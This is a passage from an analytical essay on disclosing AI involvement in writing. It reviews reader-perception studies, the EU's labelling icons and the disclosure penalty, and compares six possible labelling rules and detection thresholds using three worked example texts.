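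How much readers mind is less settled. Many of the experiments recruited volunteers from online panels, who may not be typical. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) instead used a random sample of British adults and labelled an article as AI-generated for half of them. The label made the article seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. The study also lists earlier experiments that found no significant effect on credibility or quality.

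Fiction may be different again. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or without an author line. The labels made no reliable difference to how creative, enjoyable or original people found the story, but they made a big difference to how people thought it had been produced. Readers who saw the human label typically guessed that it took 148 minutes to write, far longer than readers who saw the AI label guessed. With the sample split between three versions, the experiment could have missed a small penalty for the AI label.

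### Do readers understand a middle category?

People who want a label such as "AI-assisted" argue that readers will understand from it that a person and a model shared the work. Opponents argue that readers notice "AI", ignore the rest of the label and conclude that a machine wrote the text.

The most direct evidence on this favours the middle category. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had people judge the reasoning in comments that carried one of four labels: human, human with AI assistance, AI with human assistance, or AI. Participants then explained in their own words how they imagined each comment was made. They generally pictured "human with AI assistance" as a person's comment that AI had corrected or polished. They took "AI with human assistance" to mean that AI was the main author and a person had checked or corrected its work. Both labels describe shared work, and people told them apart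 by which contributor came first.

This was an exploratory analysis of short comments, and readers may pay less attention to a label above a long article. It still counts against the idea that readers always take a middle label to mean "written by AI". The evidence for that idea comes mostly from the label "AI-generated", which gives readers no other information.

The same answers suggest that a middle category can make a machine's contribution look smaller than it was, as well as larger. If readers take "human with AI assistance" to mean polishing, the label suits Text A, the article that a model only polished, but it would mislead them about Text C, the opinion piece in which a model wrote the 50 words that state the central claim. Readers would probably assume that the claim was the writer's own and that the model had tidied the grammar. The EU's first draft code put both kinds of text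 under "AI-assisted", and Malone's labels for authors would also allow this.

Even if readers understand a more detailed label, they may not trust the text more. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on news articles that compared no notice, a single line and a full paragraph. ChatGPT either made very small changes to a published article or wrote a new one based on it. The single line said either that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process" or that the article was largely generated with AI. The paragraph listed the tasks AI had performed, said that people had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

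| Notice | Trust in the news outlet, out of 15 | Share who would subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 50% |
| One line, light AI use | 10.4 | 50% |
| One line, heavy AI use | 10.2 | 38% |
| Paragraph, light AI use | 9.8 | 33% |
| Paragraph, heavy AI use | 9.9 | 22% |

Trust scores hardly depended on how much AI use the notice described. Subscriptions fell with heavier use, but also with longer notices. An outlet that explained its light use of AI in full attracted slightly fewer subscribers than one that disclosed heavy use in a single line.

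These percentages come from 34 people, who saw either the short notices or the long ones, so a couple of different answers would change them noticeably. Among the subscription results, only the drop from 50% to 22% was statistically significant. The long notices also differed from the short ones in content as well as length. The long notice for lightly edited articles mentioned help with structure and fact-checking as well as language, which may have sounded like more AI use than "an extra layer" in the short one.

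When asked which notice they would prefer, 22 participants chose the paragraph, even though paragraphs were associated with lower trust. Eleven preferred one line, and eight of those wanted a short notice that they could click for details. Prajod and colleagues had excluded six of their original 40 participants for not noticing or reading at least one notice, even though the instructions told everyone to read it first. Ordinary readers, who get no such instructions, would presumably miss more notices.

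One fairly large study has tested percentage labels. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to read texts such as an apology letter, a news report or a passage from a novel, and to rate the supposed author. A model had written all the texts. The researchers then told participants that some share of the text, from 0% to 100%, "was generated or edited by AI", highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the author again.

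Authors generally seemed less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable after the disclosure. The drop was largest for social and personal writing, where readers felt a loss of sincerity and effort, and smaller among people who knew more about AI. The degree of AI authorship was one of several influences. Each percentage received 90 ratings across 18 very different texts, so the study is better suited to showing a general pattern than to identifying the percentage at which opinion changes.

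A percentage may also explain little because "generated or edited" covers both a sentence with one corrected comma and a sentence that a model invented. Highlighting the affected sentences would at least direct readers of Text C to the important passage, but all of Text A would be highlighted if the model had changed a few words in every sentence.

A middle label seems worth having if it specifies who wrote the text and what the other contributor did. Readers who see "Written by our reporter, grammar corrected with AI" are unlikely to assume the text was fully automated. "AI-assisted" is harder to justify because readers have to guess what the AI did, and they probably guess that it polished the text.

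### Testing the EU icons

The EU tested its icons on users in several member states before it published the final Code of Practice. The tests measured whether people noticed, recognised, understood and trusted the icons, and how the icons affected their sense that content was authentic. People noticed all the designs easily. Versions with an explicit word, such as "modified", did significantly better on noticeability and clarity than versions without one, and respondents said the words made it clearer what AI had done. The organic logo produced a similar result.

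The Code offers "AI GENERATED" and "AI MODIFIED" icons as well as the basic one. It reports study results without sample sizes or scores, though it promises that the full study will be made public. The reported results don't show whether people who see "AI MODIFIED" imagine a few replaced phrases or a complete rewrite. Researchers could test this by showing people articles with known amounts of editing and asking them to guess what the model did.

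"Modified" was at least a sensible choice of word. The AI Act uses the term "manipulated" text, and *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of image labels, cites research in which people took "manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. A newspaper that used a model to shorten an honest article would not want its label to suggest that.

Some text that involves AI will carry no icon. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) compares the icons with the legal categories and lists AI-assisted content and minor enhancement as a separate group, for which the Act doesn't always require a visible notice. Readers who learn the two icons with words on them might reasonably assume that everything else is human work.

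### What readers make of a missing label

When only some items in a set carry a warning, people tend to find the others more believable. Psychologists call this the *implied truth effect*. According to the research review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. A public information campaign may therefore not solve the problem.

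The effect was first found with warnings about disputed claims, which are not quite the same as AI labels. Similar results have appeared with AI labels, though mostly for images and video. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies suggesting that labels can make people more likely to believe unlabelled misleading AI content, and less likely to believe true claims that AI helped to present. In the image study, which had 1,354 participants, labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images, but there were signs that people relied on the labels too much.

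Many labels are missing, which makes over-reliance on them more damaging. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked posts about politics, war and other risky topics on four large platforms. Only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified carried a label from the platform. Machine-written text is likely to be labelled no more reliably, since platforms have even less evidence of how it was made.

Because of the EU's human review exception, a missing label could mislead readers even if everyone obeyed the law. A reader who has seen "AI GENERATED" on one site may well assume that a reporter wrote an unlabelled article on another, even if a machine wrote it. AlgoSoc, the research programme behind the review by Helberger and colleagues, warns about such misunderstandings in its technical background paper. It suggests a quality label that states how AI was used and what safeguards were in place. Publishers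 could then tell readers about their checks instead of relying on them to infer the checks from a missing label.

In an older experiment, a label's effect depended strongly on its surroundings. Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles that humans had written, and presented some of them as AI-written. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles, which Jakesch and colleagues called the *Replicant Effect*. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon's bookshop as such a mixed setting, because any title can come under suspicion. The effect gives publishers another reason to label everything, since a label on every page doesn't single out any article for distrust.

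### Which uses readers want to know about

Almost everyone says they want disclosure when asked in general terms. Trusting News, an organisation that helps journalists earn trust, surveyed more than 6,000 people, and 93.8% wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. It reached them through participating newsrooms, so regular and unusually interested readers were probably overrepresented. The question also helps little in setting a threshold, because it covers both a spell-check and a wholly generated article.

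People's answers vary more when they are asked about particular uses. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), people preferred news led by humans, with AI used behind the scenes for tasks such as editing and translation. Almost everyone Prajod and colleagues interviewed was comfortable with AI in editing, and three questioned whether such uses needed a notice. Focus groups cited in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) wanted more than a bare label when AI had done something substantive. These findings fit fairly well with the EU's exemption for standard editing, though some people may be comfortable with a use and still want to be told about it.

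Fang and colleagues studied what makes disclosure seem necessary. They gave 727 people short descriptions of writing situations, some from the reader's side and some from the writer's, and varied how the writer had used AI. Participants thought disclosure was more necessary when much of the model's text went directly into the final version, and when the writer could not have produced the model's contribution alone. The purpose of the text had no overall effect, so people didn't hold a cover letter to a generally stricter standard than a story written for entertainment. The writer's effort had no significant effect either.

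The effect of direct use supports counting machine-written words, while the effect of replaceability supports looking at what the words contribute. These approaches conflict for Text C, because the model wrote very little but may have supplied an argument the writer would never have thought of.

Readers saw disclosure as more necessary than writers did. Letting AI take the lead, instead of deliberately steering it, made disclosure seem more necessary to readers and less necessary to writers. A system that relies on writers' judgement would therefore tend to miss some of the cases that readers care about most.

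### The penalty for admitting it

Writers who don't disclose their use of AI have good reason to fear losing readers' trust. Schilke and Reimann's *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. This seemed to be mainly because participants saw the use of AI as less legitimate. Trust fell under several wordings of the disclosure, whether it was voluntary or compulsory, and even when participants already knew about the AI use. It fell more when a third party exposed the use than when the person disclosed it.

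Readers distrusted machine writing before modern language models existed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an experiment from that time in which readers preferred news articles labelled as human-written to identical articles labelled as computer-written. When readers weren't told who had written each article, they rated the computer-written ones as more credible. The fiction experiment suggests that the penalty for a machine label isn't universal, and *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* cites an advertising study in which disclosure both helped and hurt.

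A disclosure penalty becomes a problem when light users of a model lose about as much trust as heavy users. If readers reduced their trust in proportion to how much the model had done, light users would lose little by being honest.

Suppose a newsletter writer loses 10 of every 100 subscribers by disclosing any AI use, and 15 if exposed for hiding it. Hiding it then loses fewer subscribers on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 10 ÷ 15, or about 67%. This threshold is the same whether a model fixed the grammar or wrote everything. A writer who used it only for grammar may be more tempted to hide it, because detectors are worse at spotting light edits.

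Now suppose readers respond in proportion to how much of the text is machine-written, so the light user loses only 2 subscribers by disclosing. If the light user would still lose 15 if caught, hiding is better only when the chance of being caught is below 2 ÷ 15, or about 13%. The heavy user's calculation hasn't changed, but many light users would now do better by disclosing.

A flat penalty can also make readers' worst assumption more accurate. Suppose 100 articles carry an AI label, 60 of them 10% machine-written and 40 of them 90% machine-written. The average machine share is 42%. If the writers of 45 lightly assisted articles stop disclosing, the average among the remaining 55 labeled articles rises to 68%. Readers who assume that "AI-generated" means mostly machine-written are then closer to right, which gives the remaining light users even more reason to drop the label.

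The evidence that people penalize light and heavy AI use equally is incomplete. Schilke and Reimann found a penalty across different disclosure wordings. In the news experiment, trust scores barely changed with the amount of AI use, but subscriptions fell further for heavy use. In Altay and Gilardi's study, people reacted much less negatively when they were given a definition that described a limited role for AI. A label that clearly indicates light use could therefore reduce the penalty for light users, provided that heavy users can't use the same label.

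## How do the possible rules treat the same three texts?

Whether someone who used a model only lightly has to admit it depends on the rule. Most of the laws, policies and proposals described so far are versions of six rules:

1. **Any machine wording.** Label a text if any of its final wording came from a model.
2. **Fixed share.** Label it if a model wrote more than a set percentage of the final words.
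3. **Tiers.** Call it "human-written" if a person wrote at least 95% of the words, and "AI-generated" if a model wrote at least 80%. Anything in between carries a note on who did what.
4. **Changed meaning.** Label it if a model changed its meaning, style or intent, or added new content.
5. **Named reviewer.** Label it unless a named person has checked the substance of the final version and answers for it.
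6. **Human mark.** Leave machine-written text unlabelled, and offer a mark for texts in which people wrote all but a trifling amount.

The 95% in the tiers is borrowed from organic food, and the 80% is only an example.

### The case for each rule

In July 2026, members of a mailing list for the programming language Haskell argued about what makes a text human. Moritz Angermann proposed calling it "human-authored" if a person exercises judgement over it, understands it and takes responsibility for it, however its parts were first produced. Tom (2026) replied by endorsing an earlier proposal, that "the best way to take responsibility for every word is to write every word". Tom would overlook a three-word phrase copied from a chatbot, but little more. This is the best argument for labelling any machine wording, because people easily skim past a sentence they didn't have to compose, and their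 promise to stand behind it may then mean little. Brazil's research council is similarly strict. Xexéo notes that it requires researchers to declare any AI use and forbids them to submit machine-produced content as human work.

With a fixed share, writers can use a little AI help without disclosing it, and they know in advance whether they must disclose. The fiction site Scribble Hub has a rough version of this rule, though it rejects stories "created mostly by AI" rather than labeling them. In the forum thread *Update content warnings to include AI usage*, a member complains that nobody has defined "mostly", and that the site has accepted several stories with a lot of AI text as a result. A percentage would define the word, though the member would prefer tags.

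Goumiri and colleagues, of the nonprofit Real Good AI, argue for tiers in *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (2026). They worry that people treat spell-checkers the same as systems that write whole documents, and then reject anything that involved "AI". Their scale has six levels, modelled on the levels of driving automation, so that creators can admit to using a helpful tool without seeming to have let it do the work for them.

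The European Commission uses the changed-meaning rule to decide what AI companies must mark. Its main attraction is that it doesn't require disclosure when a model only corrects someone's language, which matters most to people writing in a second language. Some evidence also supports the distinction. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) used 12,660 peer reviews of scientific papers, nearly all written before chatbots were common. They had three models either paraphrase the reviews or expand a few of the reviewer's criticisms into a full review. GPT-4o then judged where the point of each sentence came from. In the paraphrased reviews, 82% to 91% of sentences made points that came entirely from the person. In the expanded ones, only 7% to 27% did, and most of the rest mixed the person's point with something the model added.

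The EU chose the named-reviewer rule for published text on matters of public interest, and Angermann's definition uses the same idea. A reader who finds a mistake needs somebody to correct it. In the European Commission's examples, a machine-written safety warning needs no label if a public official approved it before publication, but a self-published, machine-written book on climate change needs one if nobody competent reviewed it.

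The Authors Guild is the best-known supporter of a human mark. The argument for it is that writers who expect to gain from the mark have a reason to use it, whereas a compulsory AI label depends on disclosure by people who expect to lose by it. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets for AI systems, cites research on voluntary nutrition labels, which makers of healthier foods tend to use and makers of unhealthy foods often don't. The study also cites experiments in which buyers paid considerably more for quality that a credible third party had verified. That supports a stricter scheme than the Guild's, which doesn't check manuscripts. Some publishers may not wait for a scheme. A reader commenting on Malone's article reports that Sarah Hall's novel *Helm* has "human written" on its cover.

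### What happens to the three texts

The fixed-share rule appears twice in the table because its results depend on the number.

| Rule | Text A: a person's article, polished by a model | Text B: a model's draft, checked and partly rewritten | Text C: a person's article with the central claim by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any machine wording | Label | Label | Label |
| Share above 25% | Label | Label | No label |
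| Share above 50% | No label | Label | No label |
| Tiers | Note on who did what | Note on who did what | "Human-written" |
| Changed meaning | No label, unless the polish changed the style | Label | Label |
| Named reviewer | No label if someone rereads the polished version | No label if the checker is named | Label, unless someone checked the claim |
| Human mark | No mark | No mark | No mark |

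A 25% limit requires disclosure for the polished article (Text A, 30% machine-written) but not for the text with the machine-written claim (Text C, 5%). Changing the number doesn't help, because any limit low enough to cover Text C also covers Text A.

Under the tiers, the publisher of Text C can go beyond omitting a label and call the text "human-written", because exactly 95% of its wording is human. Yet a model wrote the sentence that most readers will remember. If the requirement rose to 96%, the writer could still meet it by adding 250 words of background.

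Tiers don't have to depend on percentages. Goumiri and colleagues give a text Level 3 if the machine's part is not the main focus and doesn't change the text's core meaning, and Level 4 if AI substantially changes the meaning. Level 5 covers a document copied whole from a model, "regardless of subsequent human editing". Text A would probably get Level 3, Text C Level 4 and Text B Level 5. That order seems more sensible to me than ordering by word count, but someone has to decide what the core meaning is, and the writer's rewriting of 400 words in Text B doesn't lower its level.

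The named-reviewer rule produces the oddest result. Text B can go without a label because it is the only one of the three that somebody has definitely fact-checked, even though it has the most machine wording. Text A, which a person wrote, could need a label if nobody reread it after the polish.

The strictest rule and the human mark sort the three texts identically, since the rule labels all of them and the mark is given to none. The strictest rule requires a label for any machine wording, so leaving a text unlabelled implies that a human wrote all of it. But the human mark is voluntary, so a text without it may come from a model or from a novelist who never applied.

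Only the changed-meaning rule clearly separates the polished article from the other two, but it is hard to check from outside. Zou and colleagues trained software to identify where a point came from, and its F1 score fell from about 90% to about 60% when they removed clues in the writing style. They also cite a study in which detectors misclassified polished human reviews as machine-written. Polishing is also not always as harmless as in Text A. GPT-4o attributed 5.5% to 8.8% of sentences in the paraphrased reviews to the model alone. Some of those attributions may be wrong, but at that rate a 40-sentence article would contain two to four points its writer never made.

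### How measurement error moves the line

A numerical limit also has to allow for bad measurements. Suppose a regulator can only estimate a text's machine share. A false label has a cost, *c1*, which falls mainly on the writer, and a missed label has a cost, *c2*, which falls mainly on readers. If *p* is the probability that the true share exceeds the limit, labelling the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c1, and leaving it unlabelled has an expected cost of p × c2. Labelling is the cheaper choice when:

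p > c1 ÷ (c1 + c2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the regulator should label any text that is more likely than not to be over the limit. If a false label is nine times as bad as a missing one, the probability has to exceed 90%.

People will disagree about these drawbacks, and a platform may weigh them differently from its readers. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a platform that requires creators to disclose AI use and penalises those it catches hiding it. The most profitable penalty is generally moderate, because a harsh one would also drive away AI content the platform wants to keep. Under some conditions, the most profitable penalty is zero.

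Now take a limit of 50%, and suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two-thirds of estimates are within 10 points of the truth. The regulator wants at most a 1% chance of labelling a text that sits exactly at the limit. In a normal distribution, 1% of results are more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the measured share must exceed:

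50 + 2.33 × 10 = 73.3%

If every true share was equally likely before the measurement, this is the same as requiring *p* to exceed 99%, or treating a false label as 99 times as bad as a missed one. The precaution protects writers near the limit, but it also leaves many texts over the limit unlabeled.

| True machine share | Chance of a label |
|---|---|
| 40% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 60% | 9% |
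| 70% | 37% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 95% |

Text B, which is 60% machine-written, would go unlabeled about ten times out of eleven. The legal threshold would be 50%, but a text would need a true machine-written share of about 73% before it was more likely than not to be labeled.

The safety margin shrinks with the error. Detectors tend to be more reliable near the ends of the scale, which is a reason to put limits there. If the standard deviation near the bottom were only 2 points, a 5% limit would need a measured share of 9.7%. If it were 3 points near the top, a 90% limit would need a measured share of 97%.

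This works only if the error is smaller there. With the original error of 10 points, a 90% limit would require a measured share of 113%, so no text could get a label. At low shares, light edits are among the hardest things for detectors to spot.

The number of texts near the threshold matters too. In the audit of American newspapers by Russell and colleagues, the detector classed about 91% of articles as human and only 3.9% as mixed. A threshold just above zero is close to that large human group, so even a small error rate would produce many false labels. A threshold in the middle has far fewer texts around it. Mistakes there are also less serious, because a writer whose text is 49% machine-written and gets the same label as one at 51% has much less reason to complain than a writer who is labeled despite using no model at all.

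A margin also can't correct a consistent bias. If a detector regularly overestimates how much of one person's writing is machine-written, that person will keep getting false labels. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) argues that stylistic resemblance can never establish a document's whole history, and recommends preserving drafts, notes and source records during the work instead. With complete and honest drafts, the error is close to zero and the regulator can apply the 50% threshold without a margin.

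### Should the line depend on the genre?

Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of a text's purpose, but their estimate is too imprecise to strongly support a single threshold for all purposes. Their results are compatible with the odds of wanting disclosure being anywhere from about a fifth lower to twice as high for teaching texts, compared with evaluation texts. Some participants also said in their own words that the purpose mattered to them.

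The genres differ in what readers rely on. News readers rely mostly on the facts, so a named reviewer protects them well. That protection is weaker in scholarship, where an accurate text can still lack what the reader came for. In the peer reviews that Zou and colleagues studied, 28% of the human points drew on knowledge from outside the paper, compared with 2.7% of the machine's. Human reviewers also offered independent judgement more than twice as often. A carefully checked machine review may contain no errors and still not give the editor the expert opinion they asked for.

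Fact-checking matters even less for a fantasy novel, and fiction sites have mostly turned to categories. Anime News Etoile's *Cradle of Re:Zero and Mushoku Tensei to ban novels written entirely* (2026) reports that the large Japanese site Shousetsuka ni Narou announced that from 9 June authors would have to declare their AI use in one of four categories, and that it would ban stories whose whole text came from AI. A percentage would be awkward because authors seldom count the AI-written words. Even Rie Kudan's 5% is uncertain, since The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Author Who Won Award Using 2% ChatGPT* gives 2%. A mark that required 97% human wording would accept her book at 2% and refuse it at 5%.

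The case for labeling an advertisement is fairly weak, because few people read one as its writer's personal expression and laws against false claims apply whoever wrote it. Even so, Fang and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of participants thought disclosure necessary when AI writes product descriptions and taglines.

Private letters are the reverse case, since disclosure did the most damage to personal writing in the study by Nakano and colleagues. Nobody could enforce a rule on condolence letters without reading people's post, and the EU sensibly leaves them out. Whether to tell a grieving friend that a model helped is better left to the writer, as a matter of manners.

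Setting a different threshold for each genre would create disputes over which genre a text belongs to. A publisher could call a machine-written health article an advertisement, or present a political column as satire. The European Commission has already faced this problem with deepfakes, which carry lighter disclosure duties if they are part of evidently creative or satirical work. The Commission's guidelines apply the stricter duty to a deepfake that is both informative and creative. A rule for text could do the same, so that a satirical column that also reports real news would count as news.

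### Labelling passages instead of whole texts

A label on a passage avoids some of these difficulties because nobody has to calculate a share of the whole. It suits Text C very well because it points the reader to the central claim.

Highlighting individual machine-written words works badly for Text A, because a page with 300 small highlights would be unreadable. Labelling whole sentences instead would still require a threshold for each sentence, since someone must decide whether three changed words out of 25 are enough. In Text B, a person and a model may both have worked on the same sentence several times.

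Accurate passage labels also depend on recording the work as it happens. To build their test collection, Bsharat and colleagues put markers around each sentence before a model rewrote it and kept the markers in the result, so they knew which sentences the model had handled. Every word in a rewritten sentence still counted as the model's, including words it had left unchanged. Ordinary writing software could keep similar markers, but retyping the passage would remove them.

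Some of the technology already exists. For websites that want to describe parts of a page separately, Abaris recommends C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of how a file was made. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that the EU's Code of Practice encourages AI companies to let users add a visible label to a system's output. A chatbot could then provide its paragraph with the label attached, though the user could presumably delete the label.

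Passage labels still miss ideas that a writer has put into their own words. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues instead propose showing readers how many of a text's claims somebody has verified. In their study of 81 people, participants who saw an idealised version of this display were much better at telling true text from fabricated text, while those who saw no signal showed no detectable ability to do so. A real display would make mistakes, and somebody would have to pay for the checking. But it would treat the claim about the library's savings the same way whether a model wrote it, suggested it or had nothing to do with it.
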